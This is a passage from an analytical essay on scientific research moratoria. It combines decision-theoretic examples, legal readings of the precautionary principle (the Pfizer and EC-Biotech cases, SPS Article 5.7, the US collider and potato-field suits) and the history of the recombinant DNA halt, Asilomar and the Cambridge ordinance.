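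Other knowledge comes from safer, related research. Botanists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without felling the trees, and Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are like this. Biologists did something similar in the 1970s when they ran containment experiments on recombinant DNA. But results from related research may not carry over to the research that was halted. A test on a weakened strain, for example, shows how that strain behaves, and someone has to judge how far the result applies to the organism that caused concern.

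Some knowledge can come only from the halted research. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of an oil company that has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. Stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, is a more troubling example. Robock, Bunzl and colleagues argue in *A Test for Geoengineering?* that nobody can test it in the atmosphere without full-scale implementation, but other climate modellers think a smaller deployment could yield useful results within a decade.

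If Robock and colleagues are right, a total halt on deployment prevents researchers from learning anything about how the real atmosphere would respond. In the two-period example, q is then zero, and each period of waiting reduces the remaining value by a tenth. After ten periods at p = 5%, the experiment's value has fallen from 45 to about 16, and the chance of catastrophe is still 5%.

Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for doing some of the work. How much it does so depends on how large a trial must be to be informative. Suppose a pilot takes one period, settles the question and would do a tenth of the full harm if things went wrong. At p = 5% it is worth 85.5 − 5, or 80.5, far more than proceeding at full scale or waiting without learning anything. If the pilot could do the full harm, as it might with a self-replicating organism, its value falls to 35.5. This is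 worse than proceeding at once, because the committee has accepted the full risk as well as the delay.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a rule for the cases in between. Work continues, but a regulator caps how far developers may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer is learning and the developer is more willing to take the risk than society is. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar result for research and development quotas that vary with the regulator's beliefs.

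These are attractive alternatives to a total halt where small-scale work does only small-scale harm. The 2026 model assumes that harm starts at zero and grows smoothly with scale. This describes many products fairly well, but not a pathogen, since one escape may be enough to cause large-scale harm. The regulator in the model also starts with a probability that the technology is bad, so setting the cap still requires the missing p.

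### Time for safeguards and public decisions

A halt can reduce a hazard even if nobody learns more about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat this as a separate reason for going slowly, because other people can write laws or invent protections such as vaccines while developers wait. If the committee waits a year and work on safeguards in that time cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 2.5%, waiting is worth 65.25, against 45 for proceeding now. If the chance is only 1% to begin with, even a safeguard that removed the danger completely would raise the value only from 89 to 90.

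This reason for a halt depends on how much protection a year of work will produce, which is unknown. Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the extra time from a pause in AI development helps only if safety research turns it into protection, and that regulators have to write the rules before they know whether it will.

A halt can also give people time to decide what they want. A halt on heritable genome editing would let a legislature debate whether to allow it before a clinic settles the matter by going ahead. This counts as a gain if the legislature does debate it.

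### What a halt can lose

The factor of 0.9 in the example was chosen for convenience, and it is probably the assumption that critics of a moratorium will attack. Patients who die during a delay do not get the treatment a year later. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, observes that delay sometimes reduces benefits gradually and sometimes loses the opportunity for them entirely. It adds that reversibility is a matter of degree, which seems as true of halts as of experiments.

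The example shows how much benefit a delay can destroy before waiting becomes the worse choice. If p is 5% and learning is certain, waiting is better even if delay destroys half the benefit, since waiting is worth 47.5 and proceeding is worth 45. If p is 2%, waiting is worse even if delay destroys only a quarter of the benefit (73.5 against 78). So the smaller people think the danger is, the less benefit they should be willing to lose to a delay.

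The OECD describes climate policy as a case where both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions if warming turns out to be mild, and may be unable to reverse warming if they wait for proof. People who want to act now and people who want to wait can therefore both appeal to option value. In research policy, "wait until we know more" could mean delaying either the research or the restriction. During a pandemic, halting a vaccine experiment may be less reversible than letting it proceed.

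Halts can also drive away the people who know how to do the work. The best evidence comes from a rather different situation, in which American laboratories temporarily lose funding because their National Institutes of Health grants lapse before renewal. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) finds that these interruptions raised the share of laboratory staff without a job in the United States by 3 percentage points. Gaps longer than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, apparently because laboratories could not cover even a brief gap from other sources.

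The effect of a moratorium may well be smaller, because scientists can often move to a neighbouring topic and keep their salaries. Or it may be larger, because a lapsed grant usually comes with some hope of renewal, while a halt may have no end date. Either way, the finding is a reason not to assume that a short halt does little harm. If staff leave in the first few months, the laboratory may have lost them by the time the committee approves the research, and they may be the people best qualified to study the hazard.

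### What a halt has to specify

A moratorium is justified by what people learn or build while it lasts. Its terms therefore need to state what is to be learned, who will do the work and where the money will come from.

The question studied during a halt has to be one whose answer could change the decision. "More research on safety" is too vague, because no result would complete it. The 2015 call on embryo editing had this weakness. It would be better for the committee to ask whether the organism can survive outside the laboratory, and to state in advance which results would end the halt and which would extend it. An imperfect study can still be useful. If it missed one danger in ten and raised no false alarms, waiting at p = 5% would still be worth 81.

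Someone also has to be assigned to estimate the harms during the halt, or it will depend on that knowledge turning up by chance. Researchers who want to resume the work have the expertise but also a motive to find it safe, while researchers with no stake in it may lack the skills. A sensible arrangement might have the specialists do the experiments and an outside panel judge them, though this only works if the panel can follow the evidence.

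It is easy to forget that a halt needs money, because stopping research looks like a saving. Fisher and Hanemann note that information is not worth buying if it costs more than its expected value. In the example, a study certain to settle the question is worth up to 40.5 at p = 5%, but only up to 10.2 at p = 2%. A government that halts a field by withdrawing its funds can easily also cut off the safer work that could show whether the halted experiment was dangerous. It would do better to set aside part of the money for studies that could end the halt, and to start paying the staff for those studies on the day the halt begins.

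## The precautionary principle as a legal rule

A government needs legal authority to halt research until someone has studied the danger, and the researchers may challenge the halt in court. When nobody can estimate the harm, governments often rely on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. *The Precautionary Principle* (Pandos, 2025) mentions a count of about 19 versions, and an experiment that is lawful under one could be unlawful under another.

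### Four parts of a precautionary rule

Suppose a health ministry is thinking of halting an experiment on a virus. To apply a precautionary rule, the ministry has to know:

- which harms count, for example any illness or only serious and irreversible damage;
- how much evidence it needs before it may act;
- what it may do, which could be anything from paying for a study to prohibiting the work;
- whether the laboratory must prove the experiment safe or the ministry must prove it dangerous.

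The wording also determines whether the ministry may act or must act. The philosopher Per Sandin made a similar breakdown in *Dimensions of the Precautionary Principle* (1999) and treated this as a separate element, which he called the command.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this principle, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still decline to act because the measure would cost too much or because it lacks the means, since states need only apply the principle "according to their capabilities". Principle 15 does not specify how much evidence of a threat is needed or who must supply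 it.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, reproduces their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They wanted precaution whenever an activity threatened harm to health or the environment, even if the harm was not serious. They also wanted whoever proposed the activity to bear the burden of proof, and they wanted this approach applied to "all human endeavors", which would include research.

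The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is longer and more guarded. Before using the principle, officials must identify a possible harmful effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and the danger must still be unclear after that evaluation. They should take account of the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible. Any measure should be proportionate to the level of protection the EU has chosen and consistent with measures in similar cases. Officials should also compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, and revise the measure as the science develops. The Commission says a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases but the only possible response in others.

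| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | European Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Harm to health or the environment beyond what the EU has chosen to accept |
| Evidence needed | A threat, with no minimum stated | A threat, with no minimum stated | A named harm, and a scientific evaluation that could not settle the matter |
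| Measure allowed | Cost-effective prevention | Not specified, but only after a look at all alternatives, including no action | Anything from a research grant to a ban, if proportionate and open to review |
| Who must prove what | Not stated | The proponent must prove safety | Decided case by case; the producer must prove safety where a product needs approval before sale |

The burden of proof is probably the part of the precautionary principle that matters most for research. Under the Wingspread statement, biologists would have to show that a mirror bacterium was harmless before making one. Some of the evidence could come only from making it, so the rule would amount to a ban on the experiment. Drug companies also have to prove that their medicines are safe, but regulators let them run small trials first, so they can gather the evidence. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*,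 the EU's official summary of the Commission's policy, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger for most products, and the exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives.

The Commission requires officials to identify a harmful effect before they act, so an outcome nobody has thought of cannot trigger the rule. Officials don't need to know how probable the harm is, because the Commission and the courts use "risk" both for harms whose probability experts can estimate and for those whose probability nobody knows. They can act against the harms that biologists have already described for mirror life, and a halt on those grounds would also protect people from harms nobody has foreseen. But they cannot halt a line of research simply because it is new and might have unforeseen effects.

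### Pfizer and the limits of conjecture

None of the three texts was binding. The Commission described its own as general guidance that left EU law unchanged. But the EU's treaty includes the precautionary principle without defining it, and in September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance had to decide what the principle allowed.

In 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, banned four antibiotics that farmers put in animal feed to speed up growth. Doctors also used these drugs to treat people, and the Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect humans. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) reports that the EU's own advisers considered the evidence thin. Denmark had already banned one of the drugs, virginiamycin, because resistance to it might make related medicines less effective, although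 Danish doctors were not yet using those medicines. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate danger to public health in Denmark. It said nobody could make a full assessment without figures for how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that it added nothing new.

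Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court to annul the ban. The company argued that the Council was pursuing an impossible standard of zero risk for political reasons. The Court agreed that zero risk was the wrong standard and held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical danger based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". But it did not require them to prove that the danger was real or how serious it would be. The judges reasoned that a principle meant to prevent harm would have no purpose if authorities had to wait for the harm to appear.

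The Court upheld the ban because the Council had more than conjecture to rely on. The Council could cite three scientific studies of the link, and resistance to antibiotics had appeared around the world. It also mattered to the judges that resistance is "virtually irreversible" once it has developed. The Court held that the Council could depart from the committee's advice if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard as that advice. The committee's members had scientific authority but were unelected, and the Court thought politicians should decide how much risk society accepts.

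Judges who apply this test ask only whether the authorities made a manifest error. In a parallel case, they upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc although the committee had never given an opinion on that drug. According to the Court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), what scientists knew about other antibiotics of the same class was enough. Segnana approves of the division of labour between scientists and authorities, since how much danger to accept is not a scientific question. Forrester and Hanekamp (2006), in *Precaution, Science and Jurisprudence*, complain that policy-makers will appear to defer to science but let policy decide the outcome. Forrester had been Pfizer's lawyer, but the complaint has some force when the authorities can overrule the one expert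 body that examined the evidence. They must answer that body in scientific terms, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

An authority that halted a new kind of research would find its decision harder to defend than the Council did in *Pfizer*. It could cite a mechanism by which the research might cause harm and experiments on similar organisms, but no case of the harm itself. Because resistant bacteria already existed, the judges in *Pfizer* did not have to decide whether a well-argued mechanism is enough when nobody has observed the harm.

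The EU courts also review decisions to permit a substance. In 2021 the Commission renewed its approval of the insecticide cypermethrin. The legal campaign group ClientEarth reports that the EU's food safety agency had identified a high risk to honeybees and aquatic animals. The General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance, dismissed a challenge in 2024. Its reasoning, as summarised in the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*, repeated the *Pfizer* test. In December 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside. According to ClientEarth, the court found that the Commission had renewed the approval without a solid and complete risk assessment.

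Pesticides need approval before sale, so here the gaps in the data counted against the product, whereas with Denmark's antibiotics the authorities had to find enough evidence to justify a ban. PAN Europe, the campaign group that brought and won the pesticide case, objects in *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* that the Commission has opened a lengthy procedure instead of banning the insecticide.

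### Provisional measures in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a more precise rule for acting on thin evidence. Its agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, known as the SPS Agreement, covers import rules and other measures that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. A country normally has to base such measures on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception, which a country can use only if it meets four conditions:

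1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country bases the measure on the pertinent information it does have.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

The last two conditions would answer many complaints about open-ended moratoria, because a country that stops looking for evidence loses the right to keep the measure. The European Commission interprets "provisional" as depending on scientific progress rather than a fixed time limit, so a measure can last many years if the studies take that long. It adds that governments should not be able to use a tight budget to excuse excessive delay.

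In a dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2003 that the first condition, insufficient evidence, is not the same as scientific uncertainty. Evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, whether quantitative or qualitative. Japan wanted to keep out fire blight, a disease that scientists had studied for about two centuries. Some doubts remained, but there was plenty of evidence for an assessment, so Japan could not use Article 5.7.

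The distinction decided part of *EC-Biotech*, a case that the United States, Canada and Argentina brought against the EU over genetically modified crops. In June 1999 five European governments declared that they would block new approvals, and the EU then approved no new modified crops for years. The EU denied that it had a moratorium, but a WTO panel concluded in 2006 that it had applied an undeclared one from June 1999 until at least August 2003, causing undue delay in its approval procedures. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe. It accepted that regulators may be cautious, but held that they could not use caution to put off decisions indefinitely. If there was too little evidence for an assessment, the EU could have adopted a provisional measure under Article 5.7, subject to that article's duties.

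Six European countries had also banned particular crops that the EU had approved, and they did invoke Article 5.7. The panel ruled against them because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed those crops. The EU argued that a legislature wanting a high level of protection may reasonably find the same evidence insufficient. The panel replied that the level of protection a country wants does not affect whether scientists can make an assessment. This seems right as a reading of the text, though it makes the exception narrower than many supporters of precaution would like. A country that has an assessment but still has doubts can base a strict measure on the assessment itself. In an earlier dispute over hormones in beef, the Appellate Body had held that an assessment need not quantify the danger.

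A first mirror bacterium would probably meet the first condition because nobody has made one to study, but a mature field in which experts still disagree probably would not. The SPS Agreement will seldom apply to laboratory research because it covers measures that affect trade, but a legislature could copy the four conditions into a statute on research.

The European Commission claimed in 2000 that precaution was already "a full-fledged and general principle of international law". The panel in *EC-Biotech* noted that lawyers disagreed about this and declined to settle it.

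### American courts and a potato field

American courts have stopped research on narrower grounds. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it, but not to choose the safest course. The Wingspread organisers counted these studies among the few precautionary elements in existing American policy.

In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved an experiment in which plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, would spray potatoes with bacteria from which they had deleted a gene that helps frost to form. It would have been one of the first deliberate releases of genetically engineered organisms. The activist Jeremy Rifkin's group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued, and in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) a federal appeals court upheld an order stopping the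 experiment. The judges found that NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field, and they held that the test could not go ahead until the agency had done a proper assessment. They did not find the bacteria dangerous. The appeals court also lifted the part of the lower court's order that barred NIH from approving any other release.

The potato test took place in 1987, after further federal review. The plaintiffs had won a delay and a better study without having to show that harm was likely. That is a low threshold for stopping an experiment, but the agency could lift the halt by completing the study. Such a lawsuit also works only when a federal agency must approve or fund the research.

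In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva, until the American government had reviewed its safety. They feared that collisions might create a black hole or some other object that would consume the Earth. The judge dismissed the case, finding that American involvement was not a major federal action because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and did not control the machine. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 on a different ground, that a speculative fear of harm does not entitle anyone to sue.

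European plaintiffs also failed. The European Court of Human Rights refused in 2008 to order an emergency halt. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010 because the woman who brought it had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. The German judges added that the size of the feared harm, the largest anyone could allege, did not excuse her from doing so. This reasoning is close to the *Pfizer* rule against conjecture.

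### When the safety argument might be wrong

CERN's physicists did have an argument that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the stars at comparable or higher energies for billions of years, and both are still here. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), asked how far anyone should trust a very small probability that comes out of such an argument. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

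P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the reasoning is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster if this one does is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the reported figure. More careful calculation within the argument would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

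A mistake of this kind occurred in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, when the designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The yield was about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what they had predicted.

Ord and his co-authors argued that the collider's safety report could not support a risk estimate far smaller than the rate at which experts make errors. They did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. A court cannot use their formula to decide when to stop an experiment. The second term is above zero for every safety argument, so a judge who halted research whenever it was positive would halt all research. P(X | not A) is also as hard to estimate as the probability that was originally missing. A court or agency could more usefully ask whether the case for safety rests on one argument or on several that would not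 fail together, and whether people with no stake in the project have looked for flaws. The judges in the American collider cases never reached such questions because they dismissed the suits before examining the physics.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein's best-known criticism, which he set out in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance at all:

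1. The strong form forbids any step that carries a possible threat of serious harm.
2. Stopping a technology, or delaying it, usually carries such a threat too. Strict testing of medicines protects people from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients who need them.
3. So the principle forbids going ahead, stopping, and most courses in between.

Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they attend to some dangers and overlook others. They can easily imagine a vivid accident but struggle to identify the patients who die because nobody developed a treatment. He does not object to weak versions of the principle, such as Principle 15, which only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

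The objection damages the Wingspread statement, in which any threat of harm is enough to call for precautionary measures. It does less damage to the Commission's version, which requires officials to examine the consequences of inaction before they decide. But this requirement does not settle what they should do when both action and inaction look bad.

Sandin and colleagues, in *Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle* (2002), replied that supporters should apply the principle to precautionary measures as well as to the activities they restrict. A ban that creates a serious threat of its own then fails by the same standard. The philosopher Daniel Steel developed this into a test in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He takes proportionality to have two parts, consistency and efficiency. A measure is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does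 not also recommend against it. Among consistent measures, efficiency favours the one that costs less. (The Commission uses "consistent" differently, to mean that officials treat similar cases alike.)

Suppose that, in the vaccine experiment from the earlier decision table, the ministry's rule is to prevent anything with a plausible route to catastrophe. The rule forbids both the experiment, because the virus might escape, and the halt, because a pandemic might arrive that only this vaccine could stop. Maximin likewise gave a tie. Steel would change the rule until it no longer forbids the remedy it recommends. The ministry might require evidence for each step of the route. If laboratory studies support every step of the escape but the pandemic is only a guess, the stricter rule recommends a halt without also forbidding it. If a pandemic has already begun and the escape is the guess, the rule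 recommends going ahead. If stronger containment would deal with the escape as well as a halt would, efficiency then requires the ministry to choose whichever costs less.

This rescues the principle from contradiction but makes it less decisive. If the evidence for both routes is equally good, no standard of evidence will separate them, and the ministry needs some other reason to choose. An official who knows the verdict he wants can also look for the standard that delivers it, though Steel's test forces him to apply that standard to the halt as well. Sunstein's objection therefore seems to succeed against a rule that counts every conceivable threat, but not against one that applies a real evidence requirement to both sides.

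### A precautionary case for editing embryos

Pandos, who teaches law at the University of Adelaide, argues that the precautionary principle can support heritable genome editing because inaction also causes harm. Her example is Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder caused by a single faulty gene. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Symptoms often begin after age 30, and death usually follows within 10 to 30 years.

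Pandos works from a 2005 definition by UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, under which people should act to avoid or reduce harm that is morally unacceptable and "scientifically plausible but uncertain". Embryo editing clearly falls under it. Besides the two technical unknowns that Guttinger described, the tool may alter only some of the embryo's cells, and descendants could inherit any errors. But the commission also requires a proportionate response, so Pandos argues that regulators must count the suffering that a ban would leave in place, which doctors can already describe in detail. She concludes that once editing is safe and effective, a blanket moratorium will be disproportionate and regulators should permit some uses, with periodic reviews, public consultation and long-term monitoring of the children.

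Much of this depends on the words "once editing is safe and effective". Few people who support a moratorium on safety grounds would want to keep it after that point, but they disagree with Pandos about how to tell when it has been reached. The laboratory research she would allow in the meantime should help with this. Her proposal to monitor the children is more problematic, because it would produce some of the most important evidence only after any harm had occurred.

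Huntington's is also a weaker example than it looks. Pandos writes that affected families are highly likely to be unable to have a genetically related child without the disease, which is hard to reconcile with the 50% chance she gives. She acknowledges that clinics can already test embryos and transfer one without the faulty gene. For most couples, then, the harm of a prohibition is having fewer embryos to choose from, rather than having a child with Huntington's. Her argument is strongest for the very few people who carry two copies of the faulty gene, because all their embryos inherit one and testing cannot help them.

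## Halts begun by scientists: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists stopped doing some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, although no law or funding rule required them to. Half a century later, another group of biologists called on their colleagues not to make a mirror organism unless someone can show that it would be safe. Any well-equipped laboratory could already do the experiments that worried scientists in 1974, whereas nobody can yet build a mirror cell. The second halt would therefore disrupt less research, but there is also less evidence about what it would prevent.

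### The alarm over recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in animals, to DNA from a bacterium. The natural next step was to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, heard about the work from Berg's student Janet Mertz and called Berg to object. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Berg was annoyed and doubtful at first but consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that he could not be certain his own staff were safe. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who treated viruses as chemical reagents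 and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

Berg's method was so laborious that few laboratories could have copied it. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer described a much easier one that could join DNA from any two organisms. Attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and, by a smaller majority, to publish their request. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By then other scientists were asking for the new plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked".

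### What the Berg letter covered

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Stanley Cohen and James Watson, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), which became known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. It included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
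- Type 2 was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, although it warned that many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. Grace reports that the committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

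The signatories wanted NIH to set up a committee that would oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They also wanted an international meeting early the next year to review the results. They were less specific about when the halt should end, saying only that scientists should wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

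Grace and the National Library of Medicine both report that everyone observed the moratorium, including scientists who thought it unnecessary. Part of the evidence is Berg's later account, and because nobody enforced the halt, a quiet breach might have gone unnoticed. The halt also lasted only seven months, until the promised meeting, and most of the field could carry on during it.

### Asilomar, February 1975

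About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the halt should end. Several lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Berg later told Grace that the press had kept the event from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else would have to accept.

The organisers knew very little about the hazard and said so. As far as Grace can establish, people at the time thought a disaster improbable but could not estimate how improbable. The organisers planned almost entirely for experiments that were already possible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away because the immediate ones kept them busy. They expected to relax any rules as evidence came in.

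The organisers kept germ warfare and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg reasoned that the participants had no control over germ warfare and would do better to concentrate on the immediate problem. Baltimore told the opening session that genetic engineering involved so many values and political motives that it would confuse the technical discussion.

The participants also had their own interests to protect. On the last night the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what researchers and universities might owe if their experiments hurt someone. The talk frightened his audience, and Grace thinks it encouraged them to agree on restrictions the next day. Many hoped to avoid regulation by others by regulating themselves. Berg, Watson and the organiser Maxine Singer noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's less so. Pollack admitted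 that he would probably have explained the danger away if it had threatened his own work.

The organisers had meant to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus. The participants insisted on one, and the recommendations passed overwhelmingly, with Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg among the few opponents. Cohen complained afterwards that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, and Boyer called the week a nightmare. If Cohen was right, the vote overstates how much the participants agreed.

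### Matching safeguards to a guess

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that most of the work go ahead, with safeguards matched as closely as possible to the estimated hazard. They conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

| Estimated hazard | Examples | Main safeguards |
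|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | The ordinary practice of a hospital laboratory |
| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, or from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for some procedures |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Inward air flow, and host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
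| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested hosts |
| Too serious for existing safeguards | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, large cultures making harmful products | None; scientists should defer the work |

Scientists could rank experiments this way without knowing how likely any accident was. For example, they placed DNA from mammals above DNA from frogs because mammals are more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. They had much less basis for deciding how strong the safeguards at each level should be, so they started with stricter safeguards and planned to revise them.

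The participants were most hopeful about biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They believed it could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. It also gave them an alternative to either accepting the original danger or stopping the work.

Berg and his co-authors wrote that nobody knew how long laboratory bacteria survived outdoors, whether foreign DNA would help or hinder that survival, or whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. Molecular biologists did not usually study these questions, so Berg's group wanted them to work with specialists in infection and microbial ecology.

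### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The NIH committee that the Berg letter had requested first met the day after Asilomar ended. It adopted draft guidelines in December 1975, and NIH took comments on them at a meeting with scientists and members of the public, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The final guidelines, issued in mid-1976, prohibited some experiments and specified safeguards for the rest on two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, a hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

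The restriction now bound laboratories that took NIH money, and other federal agencies adopted the same guidelines. Private companies remained free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but they disagreed about the details and none reached the floor of either house. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed the guidelines anyway. Grace attributes this to social pressure and companies' strong incentives to comply, though she too relies heavily on the organisers' memories.

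### The Cambridge moratorium

In the summer of 1976, Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opposed it, and the city council held public hearings. In a recording transcribed as MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, including himself, did not know the scientists' abbreviations.

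On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the council later extended it by four months, though Talbot describes it as a six-month halt. The city also appointed a review board whose members knew nothing about recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business.

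The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board's members agreed unanimously to let the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council rejected Vellucci's amendment to ban the work completely, as Dalton reported the next day in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Vellucci then joined the rest of the council in a 9–0 vote for the board's approach.

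The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded the work. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The council prohibited any work that NIH considered more hazardous than work at P3 with EK2 bacteria. Universities had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines, and each university's safety committee had to include a community member. If NIH relaxed its safeguards for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

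Some of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, though the National Library of Medicine's history says none did. Cambridge passed an ordinance, and Talbot names five other towns, as well as New York State and Maryland, that made the NIH guidelines mandatory.

### How containment produced the evidence for relaxing

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH revised its guidelines, lowering the required containment for most experiments and exempting those it considered least hazardous. It revised them again about every three months over the next four years.

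NIH also opened the process as it relaxed the rules. After 1978 anyone could propose a change, and NIH published each proposal for comment before its committee met in public. At least six of the committee's 25 voting members had to have expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local safety committee needed two members from outside its institution.

Some of the evidence came from experiments in which scientists tried to produce the outcome they feared. *Time* described plans for "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses inside a sealed P4 laboratory at NIH. The laboratory would contain any danger, and a harmless result would give scientists a reason to relax the rules. But NIH did not adopt a full risk-assessment plan until September 1979, so the first major relaxation must have relied mainly on earlier studies and expert judgement.

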